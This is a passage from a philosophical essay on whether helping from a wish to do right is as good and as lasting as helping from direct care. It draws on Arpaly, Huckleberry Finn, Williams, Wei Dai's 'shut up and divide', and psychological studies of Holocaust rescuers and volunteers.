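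Lillehammer also describes a man who has always thought that morality requires little of him, then comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has. At first, he obeys only out of a general wish to do right. Lillehammer says we might forgive him for this, but Carbonell thinks there may be nothing to forgive. Suppose the man is a devoted painter and concludes that he must give up painting to help others. His love of painting consists of habits, skills and feelings built up over years. If that love vanished as soon as he reached this conclusion, we would wonder how much painting had ever meant to him.

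In one of Carbonell's more ordinary examples, a woman who used to drive when short of sleep decides that doing so is wrong. She still feels like driving home, so she has to rely on her wish to do right until she acquires a direct concern about the danger. The same wish can help when two direct concerns conflict, as when a mother can save her daughter from a cheetah only by hurting the cheetah.

These examples suggest that the wish to do right is sometimes valuable, but mostly as a substitute for direct concern or a check on it. Carbonell agrees that the very best people need more than this wish. She quotes Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who would hesitate to hold someone up as an ideal if their derived concern never became direct. Ben meets this standard, but Clara so far does not.

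In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly holds, like Foot and Frankfurt, that people can care about somebody without feeling anything at the time. Arpaly thinks Lillehammer overlooked this when he described the woman at the party who was tired of her husband. The woman felt no sympathy for her husband that evening, but she may still have stayed faithful for his sake.

Arpaly also proposes a way to tell the two motives apart. Suppose a very clever book convinces two good people that morality requires something they have, until now, rightly refused to do. Diana, who wants above all to do right, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares directly about the people it would hurt, refuses and says something like "screw morality, I am not going to do that". Most real people are a mixture of the two. The easier test for Clara, suggested by Hume's calm passions, is whether she would keep paying if she came to think giving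 is optional.

### Not knowing what is right

A person can want to do right before knowing what is right. In Carbonell's example, a voter has to decide whether to support a higher minimum wage, and economists who care about the poor disagree about it. The voter has no direct desire to vote either way, but she reads, listens and argues because she wants to get it right. Once she reaches a conclusion, the same desire motivates her to vote.

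Concern for the poor probably explains all this when the open question is how to help them. But sometimes people doubt the values themselves. Suppose Clara has to decide by the end of the month where her money will go, and she starts to wonder whether animals matter as much as people. Concern for hungry people gives her no reason to examine that question, and if anything gives her a reason to avoid it. Curiosity might lead her to examine it, but it might equally lead her to spend the month on a moral puzzle that makes no difference to what she does. A wish to act rightly gives her a reason to examine this particular question before the payment is due.

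That is a serious argument against calling the wish a vice, but it doesn't show that the wish should be the main motive afterwards. Once Clara has decided that animals matter, she could still come to care about their suffering directly, and many people would think better of her if she did.

Some philosophers go further and hold that only the wish to do right earns full moral credit, a view close to Kant's. Howard reports in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* that Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King think people who care directly about things such as fairness do right only by accident. Dividing a disputed piece of land fairly is usually right, but it may be wrong if it would start a war, and someone who cared only about fairness would divide the land anyway.

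This is a good objection to a *single* direct concern. It is less convincing against a person who cares about fairness, the lives that would be lost in a war, and most of the other things that matter, and who gives each a sensible weight. The wish to do right also depends on luck, because it leads people to act wrongly when their moral beliefs are mistaken, as with Kant's dutiful agent.

Arpaly argues that we can't give credit for both motives, as many people would like to. If trying to do right earns credit, then a mistake about morality should excuse people who honestly try, as a mistake about facts does. If Eve gives Sasha poison, honestly believing it is vitamins, we don't blame her. But mistakes about facts can also cancel credit. If Eve gives Sasha vitamins she believes are poison, she deserves no credit for improving his health.

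So if moral mistakes work the same way, they should cancel credit too. Ted thinks drinking is immoral, but when his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink to help her relax and talk. By this reasoning he deserves no credit, since he believes he is doing wrong. But if direct care earns credit, he deserves it, because he acted for Clarissa's good and helped her.

One could resist the comparison because Eve, who thought she was handing over poison, didn't know she was helping anyone, whereas Ted knows what he is doing for Clarissa. Perhaps a false moral belief can reduce blame without cancelling credit. But even if Arpaly is right, her argument shows only that we must choose between the two motives, and she doesn't offer it as a reason to prefer direct care.

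### Wanting a certain kind of act

So far, both sides have assumed that wanting to do what's right means either wanting a particular act that happens to be right or wanting to do right under that description. Howard, drawing on work by the linguist Janet Fodor, adds a third possibility. Suppose a Big Kahuna burger is any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. Jules tastes one and from then on craves burgers with that combination. He wants a kind of burger because of the ingredients that define it, though he has no particular burger in mind and needn't think of them as Big Kahuna burgers.

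A person could similarly want to do acts of the right kind because of the features that make them right. Kant's shopkeeper lacks this desire, since he wants customers to trust him and would cheat them if it paid. Howard says Jules would have it if right acts were those that produced the most pleasure and he wanted to do them for that reason. Rightness probably depends on many things, so a realistic version of the desire would have to respond to fairness, honesty, people's welfare and more.

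The proposal is attractive because such a person can't be obsessed with rightness while ignoring what matters about an act, and doesn't do right merely by luck. Howard presents it as provisional because it relies on disputed claims about how sentences describing desires work. The proposed desire also can't do everything that the ordinary wish to do right can. The undecided voter doesn't know which features make a minimum wage right or wrong, so a desire that responds to those features gives her little guidance.

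Clara might well have Howard's desire. Perhaps she wants to prevent terrible things when she can do so without sacrificing much, and "I ought to" is just how she expresses that desire.

### Whether rightness is worth caring about

If the wish to do right can sit beside direct care, Smith's charge seems to apply only to people who lack direct care. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, tries to extend it to everyone who has the wish. Zhang takes from R. Jay Wallace the idea that to have a fetish is to invest interest in something that doesn't deserve it. Bob collects shoes and feels towards them what other people feel towards a lover. His interest in the shoes is just as fetishistic if he also has many friends and healthy interests. Likewise, if rightness doesn't deserve our interest, direct care for other people can't excuse an interest in rightness.

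Zhang argues that rightness doesn't deserve it:

1. What makes an act right is also what gives a good person a reason to do it.
2. If an act's rightness were one of those reasons, it would be part of what makes the act right.
3. But an act can't be right because it is right.
4. So rightness gives us no reason to act, and isn't worth caring about for itself.

Howard mentions a comparison that makes the idea easier to accept. Tallness is a measure of height and has no height of its own. If rightness is likewise only a measure of how strong the reasons for an act are, then wanting rightness means wanting the measure instead of what it measures.

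The argument's weak point is its first step. On some accounts, an act's wrongness is a further fact about it, beyond the features that make it wrong. T. M. Scanlon holds that a wrong act is one we could not justify to other people, and Stephen Darwall holds that others can legitimately demand that we not do it. A man who breaks a promise to a friend harms her, but he also does something he can't justify to her, and a decent person would mind both. Carbonell compares wrongness to a final grade, which adds something to the separate marks because the teacher had to decide how much each piece of work should count.

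Even if Zhang is right that rightness gives no extra reason to act, it may still be sensible to care about it. As another of Carbonell's comparisons suggests, a positive blood test is only a sign of what is in the blood, but a patient who cares about the result is not a fetishist. She would become one if she wanted a good result more than she wanted to be well. Zhang's argument does show what is wrong with a donor who thinks this way. He would be as pleased to learn that the starving had never had a claim on him as to learn that they had been fed, because in either case he would have done nothing wrong.

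Others have questioned whether Smith's charge has a clear meaning. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, distinguishes four readings of the charge and argues that none of them applies to the Kantian view that an act deserves praise when someone does it because it is right.

Bosco instead attacks the claim that common sense is on Smith's side. Bosco's example is Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and follows the advice of dietitians and doctors. She has served her friends a cheesecake made with spirulina, an edible alga. She doesn't particularly love spirulina, and nobody thinks she ought to. A direct attachment to foods rich in vitamin K, such as leafy vegetables, would be a nuisance if she ever had to take warfarin, because patients on that drug have to be careful with them. So in matters of health, it doesn't seem vicious to want the right thing as such.

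The spinach example is of limited help because spinach, unlike a wife or a hungry child, doesn't matter for its own sake. Haley therefore overlooks nothing about its value when she treats it as a means to health. Smith can accept that her attitude to food is harmless and still object to the same attitude to people.

Bosco's other example is more damaging. Sean has come to believe that he should vote for the social democrats, but he would be better off financially under the libertarians. He decides that doing right matters more than the money, and votes that way. Smith calls this kind of motive a fetish, but few of us would call it a vice. It might be better still if Sean cared directly about the people his vote will help, but that only makes his motive second best, which is a much milder criticism.

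### When the person helped is a stranger

Stocker thought people could do some morally important things, such as feeding the sick, well from any motive. If the hospital cook makes soup purely out of duty, the soup is as good as anyone else's. Clara's monthly payment is more like the soup than the visit.

His complaint about being replaceable also has less force here. A wife would be horrified to learn that any other woman who produced as much good would have done equally well. But if Anna's charity moved from one village to another, she would go on giving with the same warmth.

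Smith's objection doesn't depend on friendship, so part of it still applies. If Clara wants the strangers fed only because that is how she can do right, she doesn't care about them for their own sake, and her help isn't kind in the ordinary sense. But help can lack kindness without being worthless or fraudulent. Hers would be fraudulent if she pretended to feel affection she didn't have, as the hospital visitor may have done without meaning to, but she has told the people who receive her money nothing about her feelings.

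How much we should regret the lack of kindness depends on whether the helper later comes to care. Carbonell imagines a very good woman who concludes that a group of troubled teenagers need her help, though they are openly hostile and she doesn't yet care about them. She helps them in the meantime because it is right. It would be absurd to tell her to wait until she feels fond of them, since they need help now and she is more likely to grow fond of them if she is there. Clara has fewer chances to grow fond of the people she helps, because she gives by bank transfer and doesn't meet them.

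Some help to strangers, however, consists largely of attention. Suppose Clara volunteers to sit with a dying man who has no family, because she thinks nobody should die alone. If he asks why she comes and she tells him this, he may be a little disappointed, though less than Stocker's patient, since he never took her for a friend. But she is hardly keeping him company if she spends the afternoon thinking about whether she is doing her duty. She has to listen when he talks about his brother's farm, and by the third or fourth visit she may want to know what became of it.

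## How an argument can remove care, 1974 to now

An argument led Ben to care about strangers, but an argument might also lead someone who already cares to feel less, or to stop acting on what they feel. Clara's critics worry that a better argument would end her payments, but if arguments can remove care, Anna is at risk too. Since the 1970s, writers have examined this risk using a boy who helps a slave escape, an imaginary society that never questions its customs, and simple arithmetic.

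### Sympathy against bad principles

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) compares three people whose moral principles he considers bad. By "sympathy" he means any fellow feeling, as opposed to a judgement about what one ought to do. He knows that sympathy can mislead, but when someone's principles are bad, it may be the better guide.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. He learned his principles in rural Missouri, where people treat slaves as property, so he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick but paddles on. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is black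 or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, so he says, "He's white," and leaves believing he was too weak to do right.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons are for handing Jim over. Jim's words give Huck no argument against doing so, and only make him less able to go through with it. If Huck had been better at acting on his principles, Jim would have gone back to slavery.

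Bennett uses Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as an example of someone whose principles overrode his sympathy. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for committing mass murder and remaining "decent fellows", and his doctor reported that Himmler called the killing a great burden. Bennett infers that Himmler kept his sympathies but acted against them, and that the conflict gave him stomach convulsions.

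Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that this account of Himmler is wrong, and finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt normal sympathy for his victims. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler said that his men owed decency only to people of their own blood, and that worrying about anyone else was a crime against that blood. He had also complained of stomach pains as early as 1928, long before the murders. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, may be a better example. According to Arpaly, his diaries show that he often felt compassion for the regime's victims, blamed it on fatigue and stress, and overcame it fairly easily.

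The American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who died in 1758, seems to have felt no conflict. He argued that God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against God is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment. He added that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer and feel no pity, because they will know that God has none and that pity would not be fitting. Bennett suspects that Edwards did not feel much pity himself, since he thought people could adjust it to suit an authority.

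If so, Edwards had little pity for his doctrine to remove. But a more tender-hearted person who accepted it would have had to regard their own pity as a mistake. In his speech, Himmler told his men something similar about pity for their victims. A doctrine that treats compassion as a mistake may be more dangerous than one that only requires people to act against it. Huck never doubts that he is allowed to be fond of Jim, so his fondness is still there when the men question him.

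### What Huck noticed about Jim

After saving Jim, Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett expects this to turn out well, because Huck is kind, but thinks he would be better off with some principles, because they help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or wrapped up in themselves. Huck wrongly assumed that he must either keep the principles he had learned or have none, when he could have used his sympathies to revise them. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this. He was an enthusiastic soldier until the First World War made him almost a pacifist, and in a poem about a man dying in a gas attack he called it an old lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting.

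Bennett does not think people should always follow their sympathies. He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have become a pacifist because of them.

Arpaly gives Huck more credit than Bennett does. On her reading, Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes betraying him wrong. If Huck were merely too soft-hearted to betray a runaway slave, his good deed would be an accident. But on the raft he has seen that Jim speaks as he does, knows much the same things and has the same superstitions. Huck never concludes that Jim is his equal, but he starts to treat him as a friend and even apologises to him.

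Arpaly thinks such people are common, and describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness and then loses sleep helping classmates. Arpaly later borrows the slang term "Jack Mormon", for someone who accepts the church's teachings but doesn't live by them, and says that some "Jacks" practise better than they preach.

If this is right, compassion can be a response to reasons that a person cannot state. Someone who gives up compassion because of an argument may then stop noticing facts the argument left out.

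Holton doubts that Huck was so unaware of what he was doing. When Twain read the episode aloud on a world tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck already felt some moral authority in his affection for Jim. He thinks sympathy gives us moral beliefs much as sight gives us beliefs about what is in front of us, immediately and involuntarily, although we can overrule both. Arpaly replies that the argument does not depend on what Twain meant.

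Either way, a fictional boy is weak evidence about real people. Holton also quotes one of Twain's memories. At ten, Twain saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly, and the slave died within an hour. Twain believed the man had a right to kill the slave, "and yet it seemed a pitiful thing and somehow wrong". He published this about fifty years later, so he may have embellished it. But he also admitted that as a schoolboy he had no aversion to slavery. Apparently the doctrine didn't remove his pity but did stop him from drawing any conclusion from it.

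In Missouri, Clara would have been more dangerous than Huck, because if she had believed what he believed and felt nothing for Jim, she would have told the men the truth.

### Losing knowledge by thinking about it

People might also lose a moral outlook without hearing a bad argument. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams drew the "notably un-Socratic conclusion" that in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge.

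Williams was thinking of what he called thick concepts, such as *coward*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. Calling someone a coward partly describes them, so it can be false, but it usually also gives people a reason to act. Williams doubted that we can always separate the description from the evaluation. To know how people will apply such a word to a new case, an outsider has to understand, at least in imagination, why they care about what it describes.

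He then imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use such concepts and never ask whether they are good ones. Suppose these people have a word, "nightguest", for a traveller who arrives after dark and whom the household must therefore feed. They can make mistakes with the word, for instance when a greedy neighbour pretends to be a traveller, and they correct themselves when they find out. So when they say that the woman at the door is a nightguest, they believe it, it is true, and they didn't get it right by accident. That is roughly what it takes to know something. Williams's argument then runs like this:

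1. People who never reflect on their thick concepts can have ethical knowledge by using them.
2. Reflection tends to disturb or replace these concepts.
3. Reflection doesn't, as things are, give people ethical knowledge that they lacked before.
4. So reflection can destroy ethical knowledge.

Some of the villagers might travel abroad, find that other people have no such custom, and wonder why arriving after dark should matter. If they found no satisfying answer, they would stop calling anyone a nightguest. They would then know less than before, although, unlike Plato's young people, they would not have lost an argument.

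The obvious objection is that if the villagers were right, what they said is still true, and if they can see that, they still know it. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, partly defends Williams, having earlier argued against him. Former users of a concept can understand it as an anthropologist would, and see that the people who use it know what they are talking about. But they can't use it themselves, because they no longer share the outlook that gave it a point. Moore (2024), in *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection*, again defends Williams's claim against the charge of incoherence.

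Williams himself recognised that Premise 1 is also open to doubt. If we think of the villagers as trying, in their local way, to discover the truth about values, then calling someone a nightguest implies claims they have never examined, and they probably never knew that the person was one. The premise holds only if we think of their judgements as part of a way of life that involves no such wider claims.

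Even if the argument works, losing knowledge is different from losing care. Some villagers will keep feeding travellers because they feel sorry for them. Others, who never felt sorry for anyone and fed travellers only because they were nightguests, may now shut the door. Reflection may also improve matters, since a villager who gives up the old rule could start feeding hungry people who arrive at noon. Williams did not advise people to stop reflecting. He thought they could gain understanding as they lost knowledge, and that ethical knowledge is not necessarily the best state to be in.

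Clara is less at risk of this kind of loss than one might expect, because she acts on a very general "ought", which Williams thinks is already a product of reflection. Someone is more at risk if she gives because it would be *callous* not to, and then begins to wonder whether it is callous to ignore people she has never met.

According to Moore, Williams also held that no amount of argument can give someone a sympathetic concern for others, which usually requires a suitable upbringing. If he was right about this too, reflection can undo an ethical outlook more easily than it can create one. Ben looks like a counterexample, although the argument may only have awakened a sympathy his parents had already given him.

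### Multiplying and dividing

Most people care about one person in trouble but care far less than a million times as much about a million. This is often called scope insensitivity. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anna's concern for one stranger is 1 and her concern for a million strangers is 10. If her concern for a group ought to equal the sum of her concern for its members, at least one of those numbers has to change.

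Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, has a slogan, "shut up and multiply". By that rule, Anna should keep the 1 and multiply it by a million. The online writer Wei Dai replied with a post called "Shut Up and Divide?", in which he asks why she shouldn't keep the 10 and divide it by a million instead.

| | Concern for one stranger | Concern for a million |
|---|---|---|
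| Before reflecting | 1 | 10 |
| After multiplying | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| After dividing | 0.00001 | 10 |
| One possible compromise | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Every row except the top one is consistent, so Anna can't use consistency to choose among the others. But her choice can determine whether she saves a drowning child. If she minds muddying her clothes to the degree 0.1, she wades into the pond if she multiplies and walks on if she divides.

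Dai (2022), in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, presents this as a challenge to Singer's argument and so to effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to help others as effectively as possible. Singer argues that because we should save a nearby child, we should also save a distant one. But as Carlsmith notes, it also seems permissible to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child. Someone who agrees with Singer that distance makes no difference could therefore conclude that it is permissible to leave the nearby child in the pond.

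Dai claimed to have done something like this in real life. After noticing how little they cared about humanity as a whole, Dai decided that it made no sense to care much about individual strangers in the news, and could then ignore a much-discussed murder case. But Dai had begun by wondering why the case interested them so little, so the argument may only have justified an indifference that was already there.

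Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher, replied that we should raise our concern for strangers to match our concern for people we know. He argued that we can see what makes our closest friends worth caring about, and that strangers presumably have qualities just as good, so there is reason to care about them too. Dai answered that how well we know people explains very little about whom we love. Fathers care more about their own children, even ones they have never seen, than about other people's, and many couples care less for each other as the years pass. Chappell explained that he was generalising from the *reasons* we recognise, and did not expect our emotions to match them.

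His reply works for someone who thinks her friends matter because of what they are like. It is less help to someone like Gaozi, who loved his little brother for being his little brother, and so had no reason that extended to a stranger.

Another contributor often doesn't want to help strangers but *wants to want to*, and has no matching wish to be indifferent. Frankfurt calls this a second-order desire, and it breaks the tie for anyone who has it, including Clara if she is glad that arguments can move her. The same contributor admitted to arguing for effective altruism by appealing to people's occasional wish to help and ignoring their more common lack of interest. Not everyone has the second-order desire, though. A nurse who can't sleep because she is thinking about her patients might sincerely want to care less.

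Someone else argued that nearly everyone imagines a perfect world as one where people love strangers. Dai replied that wanting everyone to become more caring doesn't commit you to becoming more caring on your own. Dai also imagined offering a hundred random people a machine that could make them care far more about humanity, make them care less about strangers they meet, or leave them unchanged. Dai doubted that most would choose to care more, while the opponent was confident that almost nobody would choose to care less. Both could be right, since most people might prefer to stay as they are, even if that is inconsistent.

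Dai concluded from the symmetry only that we are confused and should be uncertain, not that we should divide. This uncertainty needn't stop Anna from helping. If she thinks multiplying and dividing are equally likely to be right, and averages the results, her concern for one stranger is still about 0.5, and she saves the child. There are other ways to handle moral uncertainty, but it is hard to see why being unsure whether a child matters would be a reason not to save it.

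### Theory in place of feeling

Care may fade even when the argument is for helping. *Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)*, a 2014 essay, describes how this happened to its writer, who had spent a lot of time working out which form of utilitarianism was correct. Empathy had led the writer to the theory, but asking what it required turned helping into an external obligation. The writer began to put things off, or to act mainly to get rid of the feeling of obligation. Close to burnout, the writer stopped asking "What should I do?" and asked "What do I want to do?", which brought back some of the original motivation.

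The essay also quotes Carl Shulman, who has seen people try to favour altruism at the severe expense of their other motives. Shulman says that those motives usually return, leaving the person exhausted or disillusioned and doing less good than if they had led a more balanced life.

The writer had been trying the new approach for only a few weeks and knew this was too soon to judge it. The change also depended on having some empathy to return to. If Clara stopped asking what she should do and asked only what she wanted, she might cancel her payment and book a holiday.

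### How long a single argument might last

Some of Carlsmith's friends are moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about what people ought to do. They often tell him that they would be much less interested in helping others if they gave up this belief.

In a toy model with invented numbers, a donor gives only because of one argument, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that they abandon the argument for good. The chance that they are still giving after 20 years is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36.

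A donor may also have a second support, such as affection for the recipients. If it has the same yearly risk of being lost, the two supports are independent, and the donor keeps giving as long as either remains, the chance of losing both within 20 years is about 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41. The chance that the donor is still giving after 20 years rises to about 0.59.

If whatever ends one support always ends the other, the donor's chance stays at 0.36. If only some events end both, the chance is in between. For example, it is about 0.52 if each support's total yearly risk of 5 per cent includes a 2 per cent chance of an event that destroys both at once.

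Collecting more arguments may therefore help Clara less than she hopes. If she accepts one from Singer and another from Kant, and in both cases relies on there being facts about what we ought to do, she could lose both at once by coming to doubt that such facts exist. Affection is a better second support because it doesn't depend on that belief. But it may not be fully independent either, since someone who divides as Dai described gives up concern for strangers along with the argument for helping them.

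The model doesn't show that Anna will keep giving for longer than Clara. Anna also has only one support, and if her affection has a 5 per cent chance of dying out each year, her chance of still giving after 20 years is 0.36, the same as Clara's. The real risks could be higher or lower for either of them. Lasting isn't always good either, because a harmful habit, such as returning runaway slaves, can last for generations.

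### Refusing to be argued out of it

People who don't want to lose their concern for others can sometimes reject a premise because accepting the conclusion would be worse. Carlsmith discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Certain plausible premises imply that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, extremely happy one. Alexander compared the philosopher to a mugger who starts from the premise that drowning kittens is worse than petting them and proves that you must give everything of value to geese. Alexander said he would switch to other principles if his own led anywhere so terrible.

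This can be good reasoning. Suppose an argument that it is permissible to leave a child to drown has four premises, and I am 90 per cent sure of each. If my doubts about them are independent, I should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true. If I am much surer that I shouldn't leave the child to drown, I should conclude that at least one premise is false, even if I can't say which.

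But people can do the same with conclusions that are merely unwelcome. As Carlsmith notes, a slaveholder could have defended his way of life like this, and so could anyone who would rather keep the money Singer asks for. The method can protect care or greed, depending on what a person was already sure of. Carlsmith still thinks Alexander is right to resist being coerced by philosophy he doesn't really believe. Someone who hates an argument's conclusion, and follows it only because they can't find the flaw, is close to being forced to act against their will.

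Another defence is care that doesn't depend on a premise. If Anna simply wants the strangers to live, a refutation of Singer doesn't weaken that desire. But she may not notice when her care is too narrow. King Xuan, for example, pitied the ox without any argument, but would have needed one to help the sheep.

*Am I an Effective Altruist for Moral Reasons* describes an effective altruist who moved from an argument to this kind of care, or discovered that the care had been there all along. After reading Williams, the writer stopped believing that utilitarianism is the right way to reason about morality. The writer would still pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, "[s]o much the worse for Morality". The writer wanted as many minds as possible to have the time of their lives, and found that this wish had never depended on utilitarianism.

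Clara's critics would not have predicted that the help would continue after the argument was gone. But the writer also claims to act "in spite of what is morally right to do". Suppose the person on the other track has a right not to be killed to save others. On this view, even conclusive proof of that right would make no difference, and the person would die because nothing could correct the writer's concern for the greatest number.

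Bennett's advice avoids the worst of these problems. He accepts all his moral principles, as anyone must, but he is sure that some could be improved, so he keeps testing them against his sympathies without automatically favoring either. Ben is better placed to do this than Anna or Clara, because he has both an argument and a feeling. If someone persuades him that strangers don't matter, his concern for them gives him a reason to look for the mistake. That concern also gives him a reason to listen if someone shows him that the food he pays for is putting local farmers out of business.

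It would be a mistake to refuse every argument for caring less while staying open to arguments for caring more, even though that rule would have protected Jim. A family might give part of its food each day to the spirits of its ancestors, believing that they go hungry, while its youngest child really does go hungry. An argument that the dead don't need to eat would be an argument for caring less about the ancestors, and the parents ought to accept it.

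## Studies of helpers: which motives last, 1988 to now

Clara's critics predict that she will stop helping sooner than someone who cares. Invented cases can't test this prediction. Since the 1980s, psychologists have interviewed people who hid Jews from the Nazis, followed volunteers for years and given students the chance to take electric shocks in a stranger's place. But few of these psychologists set out to compare direct care with duty as motives, and their questionnaires often mix the two.

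### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

Midlarsky (2005) cites an estimate that about 0.5 per cent of people in the occupied countries took part in rescuing Jews. Some apparently did it for material gain, but survivors testified that others did it purely to help.

The estimate comes from *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, the best-known study of rescuers. The Oliners and their colleagues interviewed 406 rescuers, 126 people who had lived under the occupation without rescuing Jews, and 150 survivors. They then sorted the rescuers by what had prompted their first act of help.

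| What prompted the first act | Share of rescuers |
|---|---|
| The norms of a group | 52% |
| Empathy | 37% |
| A moral principle | 11% |

Rescuers in the largest category might have acted because a pastor or a resistance group expected them to. Empathic rescuers responded to the distress of the person at the door. Principled rescuers acted on a conviction of their own, such as the belief that persecuting innocent people is unjust.

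The principled rescuers are the most like Clara, though many of those who followed a group's norms must also have felt that they had to help. By the Oliners' count, sympathy was not the main motive for nearly two thirds of these people, yet they risked far more than a tenth of anyone's income. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that help without warmth is always weak. But whether following a group's norms leads someone to help depends on the group. Someone who hid a family because the pastor asked might have turned them away if the pastor had preached obedience to the authorities, just as Huck's neighbours in Missouri taught him to return runaway slaves.

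The table can't be used to rank motives, because nobody knows what proportion of people lived by principles of this kind. If one person in fifty did, principled people produced more than five times their share of rescuers, but if one in five did, they produced about half their share.

The interviews also took place about forty years after the events. A woman who took in a child out of pity might since have learned to describe it as a matter of justice, or the other way round. The categories probably overlap as well. *Definitions*, from Cal Poly Humboldt, where Samuel Oliner taught, lists empathy, learned caring norms and a moral code of justice together among the traits of Christian rescuers. The motive that bears on stability is the one that kept someone feeding a family in the attic for two years, which may not be what prompted them to open the door one night.

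Circumstances mattered too. When Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' interviews in 2000, they found that people were much more likely to have helped if somebody had asked them to. Perhaps many bystanders would have helped if asked. But people in danger presumably avoided asking anyone who seemed likely to refuse.

The Oliners' own explanation was extensivity, their term for a tendency to take on commitments and responsibilities towards many kinds of people. Einolf (2010) finds such an idea attractive because the emotional reward of helping may be enough to motivate people when helping takes little effort or risk, but seems inadequate to explain why anyone would risk their life or give away a large amount of money. Fogelman's *The Rescuer Self* similarly treats assuming responsibility as the crucial stage in becoming a rescuer, because it leads people to choose a way to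 help and carry it out. Clara assumed this responsibility when she accepted Singer's conclusion, without first feeling what Anna feels.

Midlarsky gave personality tests to surviving rescuers to see to what extent they still had the traits of helpful people. Such tests don't rely on memories of a motive, but they can't show whether the traits or the rescuing came first. Someone who hid a family for two years and was then thanked for it for decades may have become more caring as a result.

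Living people who take large risks for strangers are easier to study. Neuroscience News' *Mapping the Psyche of Extreme Altruists* describes research on people who had given a kidney, part of a liver, bone marrow or stem cells to strangers, along with aid workers and volunteer rescuers. They scored consistently high on honesty-humility. They did not report more empathy than other people, though people are not always good judges of their own empathy. They also appeared to value strangers' welfare for its own sake. So a person can apparently have direct care, in the cool form Nagel described, without being unusually tender-hearted, though it doesn't follow that Clara has it.

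### Volunteers during the AIDS epidemic

In a study published in 1995, the psychologists Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder first asked 116 AIDS volunteers about five motives, then recorded how long they served over the next two and a half years. The motives were personal values, concern for a community, a wish to understand AIDS, personal development, and a wish to feel better about oneself.

Volunteers with stronger motives stayed longer. Omoto and Snyder traced this mainly to self-regarding motives, such as gaining understanding, developing as a person and raising self-esteem. People with a generally helpful disposition found the work more satisfying and felt more at home in the organisation, but did not stay longer. Omoto and Snyder suggested that humanitarian intentions may not be strong enough to keep volunteers doing such hard work.

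This looks equally bad for Clara and Anna, because the "values" motive covered both a humanitarian obligation to help and enjoyment of helping. We can't tell from the study whether duty or affection did worse. It does suggest that someone who gets nothing out of helping is at risk of stopping. Clara gets very little from a bank transfer, though she gets more if she takes satisfaction in living by her principles, as Singer hoped donors would.

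Volunteers with less support from friends and family also stayed longer. Omoto and Snyder's participants may have found company in the work that they lacked elsewhere, or people with busy social lives may have had more demands on their time. It would be rash to apply the findings directly to donors, because the sample was small, everyone in it had already chosen to volunteer, and the cause carried a stigma that famine relief does not.

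Later research did not always favour self-regarding motives either. Pavey, Greitemeyer and Sparks (2012), in *I Help Because I Want to, Not Because You Tell Me to*, cite several studies in which people with stronger prosocial values helped more, and work by Marcia Finkelstein and Louis Penner in which people who had made volunteering part of their identity kept it up for longer. This is close to what Korsgaard would expect. If Clara comes to think of herself as a person who gives, cancelling the payment will conflict with her view of herself as well as with the argument for giving.

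### Pressure and principle

Many studies compare people who choose to help with people who feel pushed into it. Most rely on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, in which motivation ranges from autonomous to controlled. Motivation is autonomous when people act from interest, enjoyment or their own values, and controlled when they act because of rewards, punishments, guilt or pressure.

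Clara's motive could be controlled or autonomous. *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard and Autonomy Support* explains how the theory classifies motives that a person has taken in from others. Someone may feel compelled to act because their self-esteem depends on it. Psychologists call this introjection and count it as controlled, even though nobody else is pressuring them. Or a person may recognise that an activity is important and make that judgement their own, which counts as autonomous even if the activity doesn't interest them. If Clara pays every month as if it were a fine, her motive is introjected. If she approves of being moved by the argument, it is autonomous, although she feels no affection in either case.

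Findings that controlled helping goes badly therefore apply to the resentful Clara. Netta Weinstein and Ryan published the most influential findings of this kind in 2010. In their first study, students kept a daily diary of whether they had helped anyone, why, and how they felt. They reported greater well-being when they helped for autonomous reasons, but not when they helped for controlled ones.

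A diary can't show whether choosing to help improves people's mood or whether a good mood makes them more willing to help. In their second study, Weinstein and Ryan therefore controlled who got to choose. Some students decided how much money to share with another participant, while the experimenters told others how much to give. Students who gave more felt better afterwards, but only if they had chosen the amount themselves.

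The experiment shows that being ordered to give removes the pleasure of giving, at least for students and small sums. It doesn't show what happens when someone gives because of a principle. Clara had as much choice as the students who set their own amount, but she lacked a wish for the recipients' good, which the experimenters did not vary.

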